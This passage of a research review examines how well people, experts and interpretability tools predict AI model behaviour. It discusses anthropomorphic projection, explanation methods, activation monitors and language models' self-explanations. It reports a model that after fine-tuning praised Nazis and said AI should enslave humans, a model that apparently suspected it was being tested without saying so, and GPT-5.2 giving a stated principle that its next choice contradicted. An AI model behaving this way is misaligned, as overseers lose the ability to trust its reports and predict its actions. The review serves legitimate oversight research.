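A score of 1 means that the average prediction matched the AI's choice, and 0 means that it matched people's own choices. In the first row of the table, the prediction was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from people's own, so the score is 1 − 17.3 ÷ 21.7, or 0.20. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The third row's score of 0.15 is slightly too high, because the formula uses only distances and ignores direction. GPT-4o was more cautious than people in that bet, but people expected it to be bolder.

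People's predictions also leaned towards their own personal choices, which He and colleagues call *self-projection*. For each decision they fitted a straight line:

predicted AI choice = constant + ρ × the person's own choice

If people ignored their own preferences when predicting the AI's choices, ρ would be 0. The estimates ran from 0.15 to 0.49, and all were clearly above zero. In the simplest giving task ρ was 0.35, so people who gave 20 tokens more themselves typically predicted that the AI would give 7 more. GPT-4o's average is the same whoever is guessing, so these differences between their predictions can only be error. People's own choices are somewhat noisy, which lowers the estimates. Correcting for this in the six risk and giving tasks raised the estimates to between 0.41 and 0.55.

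To test whether people were just re-entering numbers they remembered from their own choices, the researchers added a tenth prediction, about giving away part of 200 tokens, which nobody had faced as a choice. People who had been generous in the other giving tasks again expected a more generous AI, while their bets explained very little of this prediction. This suggests that they were projecting a trait, generosity, as well as particular numbers.

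When another 300 people predicted the choices of other people instead of an AI, they projected their own preferences about as strongly. On average, ρ for the AI was 0.87 times ρ for other people. Projection led to smaller errors about other people because they really are fairly similar to the person guessing. In the simplest giving task, the average prediction was about 4 tokens too high for other people and 17 too low for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, but the gap is large.

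Experience with AI didn't seem to help. Participants reported using generative AI about two days a week on average, and He and colleagues found no significant reduction in self-projection among more experienced users, nor any sign that they predicted more accurately. This isn't strong evidence that practice is useless, because someone can use a chatbot every day to write emails without learning how much money it would give to a stranger, and a sample of 300 may be too small to detect a modest benefit. Practice with feedback on the relevant behaviour might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

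These errors could lead people to delegate too much, and He and colleagues use a simple model to show that improving an AI can then make its users worse off. Suppose a user has no time to study a decision, and her own guess would typically miss the ideal choice by 1 unit. An AI misses by 2.1 units, but because of anthropomorphic projection she expects it to miss by half that, 1.05, so she makes the decision herself. The developer then improves the AI until it misses by 1.9. She now expects a miss of 0.95, hands over the decision, and ends up 1.9 units from her ideal instead of 1.

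GPT-4o is an old model, and it had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models' choices may be more or less like people's. He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist even so, because people with different tastes will still be predicting the same output. That seems plausible, although some of the projection would be correct if a model adapted to each user's tastes.

### Inferring one ability from another

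In everyday use, people learn about a model by watching it answer questions, and then guess what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues studied how people make these guesses. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of tests for language models.

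For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, which is sensible because knowledge of a television sitcom is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision when the first answer was wrong and a 32% chance when it was right. People seemed to treat failure on an easy question as a bad sign for harder ones, but to learn little from success on one.

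A person who can't add probably can't do calculus, but a language model's abilities don't have to come in the same order. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out who was playing where after some footballers swapped positions, then got an almost identically worded question wrong. It also solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

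Vafa and colleagues then asked which of eight models would perform best if people used each one only where they trusted it. When a mistake counted no more than a missed opportunity, GPT-4, the most capable model, scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca, the weakest, scored 0.466. But when users insisted on 99% confidence, which amounts to giving a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. They doubted GPT-4 slightly less on those questions, presumably because its correct answers elsewhere had impressed them.

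The reversal is very small, although it has become a standard warning that stronger models can mislead people. The gap between first and last place was 0.013, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the confidence ratings in this step came from BERT's imitation of people. It's safer to conclude that GPT-4's advantage vanished when mistakes were heavily penalised than that GPT-4 was worse. People had also seen only one answer from an unnamed model, whereas a regular user sees hundreds.

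Later research supports the broader point that people expect AI systems to be like humans. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, cited by He and colleagues, people wrongly assumed that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for a language model. Karny and colleagues found that users also misjudge chatbots' traits. Work on agents by Rabanser and colleagues suggests that if an agent often fails tasks it solved on an earlier run, one correct answer is weak evidence that it will answer even the same question correctly again.

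### When people predict complex systems well

People can predict some AI systems very well, including complicated ones. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that this happens when an algorithm meets three conditions:

- **Available.** The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by their number of likes meets this condition. Ranking them by the share of their punctuation marks that are commas doesn't, because hardly anyone would think to look.
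- **Compact.** The algorithm follows a single idea, or a few that people naturally group together. Ranking by writing quality is compact. One algorithm in the experiment favoured good writing or bad writing depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes, and that isn't.
- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. They will agree about which of two posts is newer. They may disagree about which is more "caring" if the algorithm relies on a model that is only moderately good at detecting it.

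The term "aligned" is narrower here than in AI safety, where it usually means that a system has the goals or values its developers intended.

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X, covering every combination of conditions met and failed. They assigned about 50 of their 1,250 participants to each. Participants looked at a feed ranked by their algorithm, with no description of how the algorithm worked. They practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback after each attempt, and then did the same without feedback.

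When an algorithm met all three conditions, participants were right 85% of the time on average. For the others, the average was 54%, barely above chance. Participants were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions and 61.6% on the easiest of the others, so the two groups didn't overlap. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no clear difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a small benefit.

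People predicted some algorithms well even though the computation was complex. Three of the five algorithms that met all the conditions used complicated models. One used a deep learning system to detect severe toxicity, and two used GPT-4o to score writing quality or how factual a post sounded. People predicted all three with an accuracy of about 80% or more, without knowing how the models worked inside. But they did little better than chance on an algorithm that only counted words such as "I" and "me". A person could do that count by hand, so the algorithm easily meets Lipton's strict definition of simulatability, but this doesn't help someone who never guesses that it counts pronouns.

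Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Those who described it exactly right predicted 97.5% of the rankings, so finding the rule was harder than applying it. Only 133 people gave a close or completely correct description, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. The rest tended to rely on familiar ideas. Among people whose algorithm did not use likes, replies or other engagement, 44% thought engagement played a part. When their first idea failed in practice, some added more factors without saying how the factors fitted together, which made their theory hard to disprove and of little use for prediction.

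However, people with a wrong theory can still predict well. One participant always picked the post with fewer words and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views, because length happened to correlate with that ratio in these posts. People who thought that the likes algorithm counted retweets could also have scored perfectly, because both rules gave the same order for every pair compared. This is a problem for using prediction scores as a measure of oversight. A bank supervisor could correctly predict a loan model's decisions for months by looking at income, even though the model used postcodes. The supervisor might start making mistakes only when the bank opened a branch in a poor area with a few rich residents.

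Ranking posts is also a fairly easy task. There were only two possible answers, and the two posts in each pair were ranked far apart, so there were few close calls. The algorithms never changed, while real feeds change often and adapt to each user. All the posts were about politics, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot. The researchers decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they admit that some were contrived. A language model that writes code or negotiates by email has no single rule for a participant to discover.

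The third condition raises a deeper problem for oversight. If an algorithm ranks posts by toxicity and its rankings match the participant's own view of what is toxic, she can predict them by judging the posts herself. In the same way, someone can predict a mostly accurate model by knowing the right answers. This method fails when the system's output differs from the person's judgement, which is when an overseer most needs to know what the system will do. Popowski and colleagues say their theory would need extending to cover predicting errors, which often requires some knowledge of how a system works inside.

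The same shortcut could explain the earlier results. The students expected the spaceship to fly as they would have flown it, and people expected GPT-4o to share money roughly as they would have. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but it fits all of them. It also suggests that people will be worst at predicting AI behaviour that is least like a human's.

### Do experts do better?

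The participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Researchers who study language models might predict better, and a developer would be more likely to rely on them. But few of their forecasts seem to be public, and the best-known example is poorly documented.

In February 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues reported a finding they called *emergent misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o extra training on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code. It gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know about the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the finding, quotes Evans's account of the survey. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising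 each would be. They found the real results "highly surprising", particularly the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and said that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

Mixing the real results with invented ones was a good idea because it prevents hindsight from biasing the ratings. After publication, many people said the finding was obvious. Another commenter claimed to have predicted it but admitted to being surprised anyway. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, that prediction was only that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This is true, but it would have done little to help a developer decide whether to train on a particular set of code.

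Even so, the survey is weak evidence about how well experts predict models. Neither of Evans's descriptions gives the number of respondents or their ratings, and a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so it can't be scored for accuracy. The bigger problem is that the result became famous partly because it was surprising. A fair test would also include the many experiments that turned out as everyone expected. The survey does show that a serious change in a model's behaviour can surprise specialists. The team itself found the effect by accident. They had trained the model for another project, about whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and noticed that it rated its own alignment with human values as low. They then checked whether that rating was right.

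*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a more carefully scored test of a related skill, predicting which of two AI research ideas works better. The participants were 25 researchers in natural language processing. For each of 45 pairs of ideas, such as two methods for improving a model's reasoning, five researchers with a relevant background predicted which had performed better in published tests, spending about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but that figure is inflated because the best researchers were chosen by their scores on the same test.

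With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the experts could be somewhat better than chance. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult. Someone who can't tell which of two new methods will perform better may still know very well how a familiar model behaves. Wen and colleagues do show that general expertise in the field, even with publications on the topic, doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about experiments.

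It would now be fairly easy to properly test how well experts predict model behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make it noticeably more prone to a fault such as flattery or deception. The answers are known because the researchers trained the models and measured the results. So far, only language models and statistical formulas have been tested on these questions. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. A formula that combined a few clues, including how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments, did much better.

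If experts took the same test, their raw accuracy could be misleading, because the fault increased in only about 22% of the test cases and always answering "no" would score about 78%. The experts should also see the earlier rates before they start. Otherwise, a poor score might only mean that they didn't know how common each fault is.

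## Do explanations produced by analysis tools help people predict a model?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of tools that analyse a model and show people something about how it reaches its outputs. These tools alter the model's inputs or read its internal numbers, so they don't rely on what the model writes about itself. In the main experiments published between 2018 and 2022, they made people no better at predicting the model, with a few exceptions. Newer tools read the internal activity of large language models, but few studies seem to have tested whether these help people predict anything.

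### What the tools show

Suppose the supervisor wants to know why the loan model rejected file 201. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple sum to the results, with a weight for each fact that seems to matter. She might see that the missed payment has a weight of 0.4 towards rejection and the steady income a weight of 0.2 against it. The sum approximates the model only for files similar to file 201, so the weights may be quite different for a richer applicant.

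A tool called Anchors uses similar sampling to find a rule, such as "if the applicant has missed a payment and earns less than 30,000, the model will almost always reject". When an applicant meets these conditions, the other facts in the file should rarely change the decision. The rule doesn't help people predict the model's decisions about other applicants.

The supervisor might find it easier to reason from a *prototype*, a similar example that the model uses for comparison. In Hase and Bansal's version, the target model turns each input into a list of numbers, finds the closest prototype, and gives that prototype's output. To use this method, the bank would have to replace its existing loan model with one that works this way. Hase and Bansal also built a *decision boundary* tool, which searches for a small set of edits that would change the output and shows them one at a time.

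For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the output. Some methods cover up one patch at a time and measure how much the model's confidence falls. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses the later layers of the network and tends to mark broad regions.

The last kind of tool converts a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, into something a person can understand, such as a score for "empathy" or a sentence of text.

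### Practice helped more than explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a model that answered questions about photographs. Each of the 280 online workers saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right. The researchers scored the workers on the last 50 images, for which nobody got feedback.

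Without feedback, workers were right 62.7% of the time about whether the model would succeed, slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always saying yes. Feedback raised this by about 13 points. It helped even more with predicting the exact answer, raising accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so the workers had learned more than which answer was common. The model had some consistent quirks they could learn. When asked about the colour of a small object, it often named the main colour in the picture, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime".

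The researchers also gave some workers one of three explanations: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and words the model weighted most heavily, or a Grad-CAM heat map. They showed the explanations with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. None of these made a detectable difference. Hase and Bansal list this study among those that gave people explanations for the same inputs they were tested on, but leakage would have raised the scores, so it can't account for the lack of benefit. The study may have missed a small benefit because its 280 workers were divided among so many conditions.

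The heat maps probably did contain useful information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for a similar network given the question and a description of the image. These networks had far more than 50 examples to learn from, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing them with people. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

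### Five methods, tested on 32 students

Hase and Bansal ran a more careful comparison, designed to prevent leakage and knowledge of the right answers from raising people's scores. Their 32 undergraduates had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and had to pass a screening test on the explanation method they would use. The students gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of target model. One kind classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from records about individuals whether each person earned over $50,000 a year.

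The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns of figures and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
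| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold, for LIME and prototypes, are statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are wide, so several of the other methods could still have a useful effect. If the methods had no effect, results as large as the two in bold would occur by chance 1.4% of the time for LIME and 3.2% for prototypes. Those figures would usually be convincing for a single comparison, but each half of the table has ten, and neither result meets the 0.5% threshold that a strict correction would require.

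In the last two columns, accuracy averaged over the five methods rose by about 6 points on altered inputs and hardly at all on new ones. Students could see the explanation while making predictions about altered inputs, but had to make predictions about new inputs from memory, which some of them said was difficult. Explanations may therefore be more useful when people can see them while predicting than when they study them beforehand. Practice between the two rounds could also have raised scores on altered inputs, but it should have helped with new inputs too, and there is little sign that it did.

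The model rated the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks". The altered review kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so it was reasonable to expect the same output. Three of six students predicted the output correctly before seeing an explanation, and five of six did so with LIME or prototypes.

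The second review, also rated positive, began "A bittersweet film". The altered version began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, and the model rated it negative. The Anchors rule required only that the review contain the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which wrongly suggested that changing a few words would make no difference. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the change after seeing an explanation. An explanation can accurately describe what was enough to produce an output without showing what would change it, which is what a person needs to know to predict the effect of an alteration.

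Students rated the combined explanation among the best of the five, although it had no clear effect on their predictions.

### Even a simple model was hard to predict

These explanations might have failed because they simplified models that were too complicated to summarise. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) included a model simple enough to explain exactly. It classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake by adding up fixed weights for the words in each review. They also tested BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. Both models were right nearly 90% of the time, but people can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

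The 173 participants each worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. They could watch the output change as they typed. Most groups saw highlighting of the words that affected the model's output while they edited the practice reviews, but not the test reviews. The average participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts, far more than the 16 study examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

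Even so, people could barely predict the simple model. They were right 53.1% of the time without the word weights and 54.5% with them. For BERT, they were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them, depending on the type of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant. These results are stronger evidence against the explanations than the earlier studies provide, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. The estimated effect of the word weights ranges from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The accuracy figures also include every guess, even those made before a participant had seen any explanation, so they would understate any late improvement.

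Word weights may not help much because a person would have to remember dozens of them and add them up. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could simulate a house-price model with two inputs but not one with eight, although both were simple sums. This supports Lipton's argument that a model's size matters more than its type.

Participants did better at editing, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation. On the test reviews, people who had practised with the simple model's word weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for people who had practised without them. That difference is borderline because its margin of error just includes zero. For BERT, neither LIME nor a similar highlighting method helped on the test reviews.

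A cruder aid, based on a simple word-weight model, worked much better. The researchers trained this model to imitate BERT, and it gave the same output about 88% of the time. They showed participants the 20 words it most strongly associated with genuine reviews and the 20 it most strongly associated with fake ones, along with highlighting based on its weights. These participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on the test reviews, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations. They also reversed its output on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4%.

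But the same participants were no better than the others at predicting BERT's output. Someone can know which words push a model towards "fake" and still be unable to predict how it will classify a long review whose words push in both directions. A bank supervisor with this kind of knowledge could find weaknesses in the loan model (as could an applicant who wanted to cheat), but she might be no better than before at predicting its ordinary decisions.

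### Heat maps show where, but not what

The clearest benefit from any of these tools came in an experiment with pictures of huskies and wolves. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of heat map on 1,150 people, each of whom took part in one condition of one task. In each of three rounds, with different images each time, participants saw five examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The heat maps appeared only on the examples, but participants could look back at these while predicting. One group saw maps computed without the model, to check whether having something colourful to look at would make people pay more attention.

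This table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the conditions.

| Map shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

For huskies and wolves, the researchers had trained the model on biased pictures, so it classified them mostly by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, which removed more than half of their errors. Popowski and colleagues' theory would explain this well. The rule was a single idea that people could easily apply, but they might not have thought of it without a map that highlighted the snow.

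With leaves, three of the six methods gave statistically significant gains of about 8 to 10 points. No method helped with foxes, a pair of species that the model often confused. Grad-CAM scored best for huskies and worst for foxes, although the differences between methods for foxes could be due to chance. Colin and colleagues included the foxes specifically to test whether heat maps help people understand a model's failures, so the task where the maps did not help is probably the one most relevant to oversight.

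The researchers considered three possible reasons why the maps failed there, including that the maps were unfaithful and that they were too complicated to read. A common way to measure a heat map's faithfulness is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see how far the model's confidence drops. By this measure, the maps for foxes were no worse than the others. In the two tasks where heat maps helped, the methods with the best faithfulness scores tended to be among the least useful. The maps' complexity didn't explain the results for foxes either.

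The third explanation fitted best. A heat map shows where the important region is but not what about it matters. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the person still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. With the huskies, the location was enough because snow and grass look so different. Colin and colleagues measured how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in many other ways.

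### Reading a model's internal activity

The studies described so far used image and text classifiers far smaller than today's language models. Tools for newer models often start from the models' activations (their internal activity). In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built such a tool for people who design their own chatbots. It used the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to measure traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily).

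To measure empathy, for example, the researchers first obtained pairs of instructions, one asking for warmth and the other for detachment. They ran the model under both kinds of instruction in situations such as a friend losing a job, and recorded its activations. The average activations under the warm instructions, minus the average under the cold ones, gave a list of numbers **b** that represents the direction of empathy. When a user writes new instructions for a chatbot, the tool takes the model's activations **a** at the end of those instructions and calculates how far they extend in that direction:

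score = (**a** · **b**) ÷ ‖**b**‖

Here **a** · **b** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. The tool then rescales the score and shows it on a circular chart beside the scores for the other traits.

In the experiment, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and then predicted how strongly it would show each trait. About half then saw the chart, and everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes. For 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, the predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores. People expected more honesty and encouragement than the tool measured, and less sycophancy.

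The scores came from the model's activations before the conversation began, and nobody compared the predictions with what the chatbots went on to say, so this finding doesn't show that people misjudged how the chatbots behaved. The researchers had checked the scores against the amount of each trait specified in a set of artificial instructions, and the match was good for empathy, moderate for sycophancy and poor for making things up. People's predictions also rose and fell with the scores for every trait, so their errors were mostly in the level they predicted. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that some of those errors may come from converting a coarse rating scale into the tool's units.

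The experiment also can't show whether the chart helps people predict a chatbot, because participants made their predictions before seeing it and didn't make them again. The researchers only asked them afterwards how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the answers were about the same with and without the chart. Participants who had seen the chart wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots.

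The people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at about 6 out of 7. At the end, they also reported more trust in their chatbot than the people who didn't see it (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13), which the researchers attribute to the chart. However, their trust was already slightly higher before they saw the chart, and the change from start to finish didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the chart does raise trust without improving predictions, it could make an overseer less careful.

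One participant's comment suggests how such a tool could be useful. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, but the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising these, and the chatbot then gave false information. A proper test would check how often such warnings come true and whether people who see them predict the chatbot's replies more accurately.

Other tools use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A common way to label a feature is to give a language model examples of text that activate it and ask for a description. The description scores well if it lets the language model predict how strongly other texts will activate the feature. This tests prediction of a number inside the model rather than of the model's behaviour. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026)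 points out that such labels are based only on when a feature is active, not on how it influences the model's behaviour. A supervisor might learn that the loan model has a feature for "missed payments" without learning whether that feature makes rejection more likely.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that partly fills this gap. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the tool shows text that activates a feature and charts how the model's predicted topics vary with the feature's strength. Users can also type in their own text to see whether it activates the feature. This is much closer to what someone predicting the model needs, although the chart can't prove that the feature causes the output.

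A more ambitious approach turns activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains much of the information in the activation, but a person may misunderstand the description, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable text. The descriptions still became more informative during training.

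Anthropic, where the researchers work, used this method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method helped reveal cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. It also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Both results are about diagnosing a model. Knowing that a model suspects a test is valuable, but an overseer would still need to work out what the model will do differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

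*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't help people predict the model, because it only has to flag possible problems.

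### When is a tool likely to help?

The tools seem to help most when people can apply what they learn from one case to the next. Every income record has the same few kinds of fact, so a student who learns from LIME that one of them matters can look for it in the next record. A weight for the word "bittersweet" helps only when another review contains that word. This may be why LIME did better with income records than with film reviews, although the study was too small to be sure. The snow behind a wolf is like a fact in a record, because every picture has a background to check. By this reasoning, a bank is more likely to benefit from using LIME on a loan model with ten inputs than on a language model that reads applicants' letters.

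A bank should also compare any tool with simple practice at predicting the model. The workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study improved a great deal by predicting 50 outputs and seeing which predictions were right, and this kind of practice costs almost nothing. The bank could give half its supervisors the tool and the other half the same amount of time to practise on past decisions with feedback, then test everyone on new files. Few of the experiments above made this comparison, because most compared the same examples with and without explanations.

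A tool could be most valuable for predicting behaviour that never appears in the examples people practise on. Suppose the loan model rejects nearly everyone from one small postcode, and none of the supervisor's past files came from there. Practising on those files wouldn't reveal the problem, but a tool that examined the model directly might. None of these experiments tested this. Researchers could test it by training a model to respond to a rare feature, showing people examples that don't include it, and comparing how well people with and without the tool predict the model's output when the feature appears.

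## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

A language model's explanations in words cost less than an analysis tool and are much easier to read. If the bank's loan model is a language model, the supervisor can ask it why it rejected file 201. Experiments so far give little sign that the answer would help her predict the model's decisions on other files, although it would probably make her feel better able to predict them.

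### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

Self-explanations come in two kinds. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out steps before it answers, while in a *post-hoc* explanation it writes a justification afterwards.

Reasoning written before the answer seems more likely to be faithful, because a language model produces each word from the text so far, including the steps it has written. But the answer may still depend mostly on something else, such as the applicant's postcode. The postcode could make "reject" nearly certain before the model has written anything, and the four sentences about payment history that follow might change nothing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that if a model often reaches correct answers after writing invalid steps, readers can't take the steps as straightforward evidence of how it reasoned. Users of commercial models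 often can't read the original steps. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead.

A justification written after an answer can't have influenced it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model writes such a justification by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached the answer. Developers train models to write coherent and helpful text, so the justification will usually sound reasonable whether or not it is true.

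Mayne and colleagues found an example of a misleading explanation from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In a moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would continue straight and kill the women.

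It is hard to test directly whether an explanation is faithful. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works internally. This is a serious limitation for a researcher studying those inner workings, but less so for a supervisor, who mainly needs the model's next decisions to be consistent with the reasons it gave for earlier ones. However, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

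### What an explanation implies about the next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* was the first study to test whether people can use a model's free-form explanations to predict its answers to related questions. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it wasn't.

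The study scores explanations with two measures. *Precision* is the share of predictions that are correct, counting only the follow-up questions that the explanation lets people answer:

precision = correct predictions ÷ follow-up questions with an answer people could infer

*Generality* is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose the loan model's explanation is that it rejects anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. The supervisor looks at ten altered files, and the explanation implies a decision for eight of them. If she uses it to predict those eight decisions and gets six right, the explanation's precision is 75%. Its generality is low if the eight files are nearly identical and higher if they describe very different applicants.

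Online workers who had passed a qualifying test made the predictions for yes-or-no questions about general facts. GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%. GPT-4's had 81% when it gave its reasoning before the answer and 84% when it justified the answer afterwards. Neither kind was clearly more precise, although the researchers had expected reasoning written first to be. More general explanations were neither more nor less precise. The published version of the study adds that the models' explanations were far less precise than those written by people.

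The Casablanca explanation is coherent and factually sound, but it still led readers to the wrong prediction. This helps explain why precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The researchers concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

The study can't show whether the explanations helped people reach 80% precision, because nobody made the same predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the follow-ups, a person who knew the facts could have predicted roughly 76% of their answers without reading any explanation.

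The annotators did seem to use the explanations, though. When the researchers made the models justify the answer they hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. A bad explanation can therefore make people's predictions much worse, but this result doesn't measure how much a normal one helps.

### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a page of text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks each explanation into separate elements, such as "include the key event" or "recommend seeing a specialist". If an explanation applies to a new input, annotators check how many of its elements appear in the model's new output. The annotators don't predict the output, so the score assumes that a reader would expect every element to appear.

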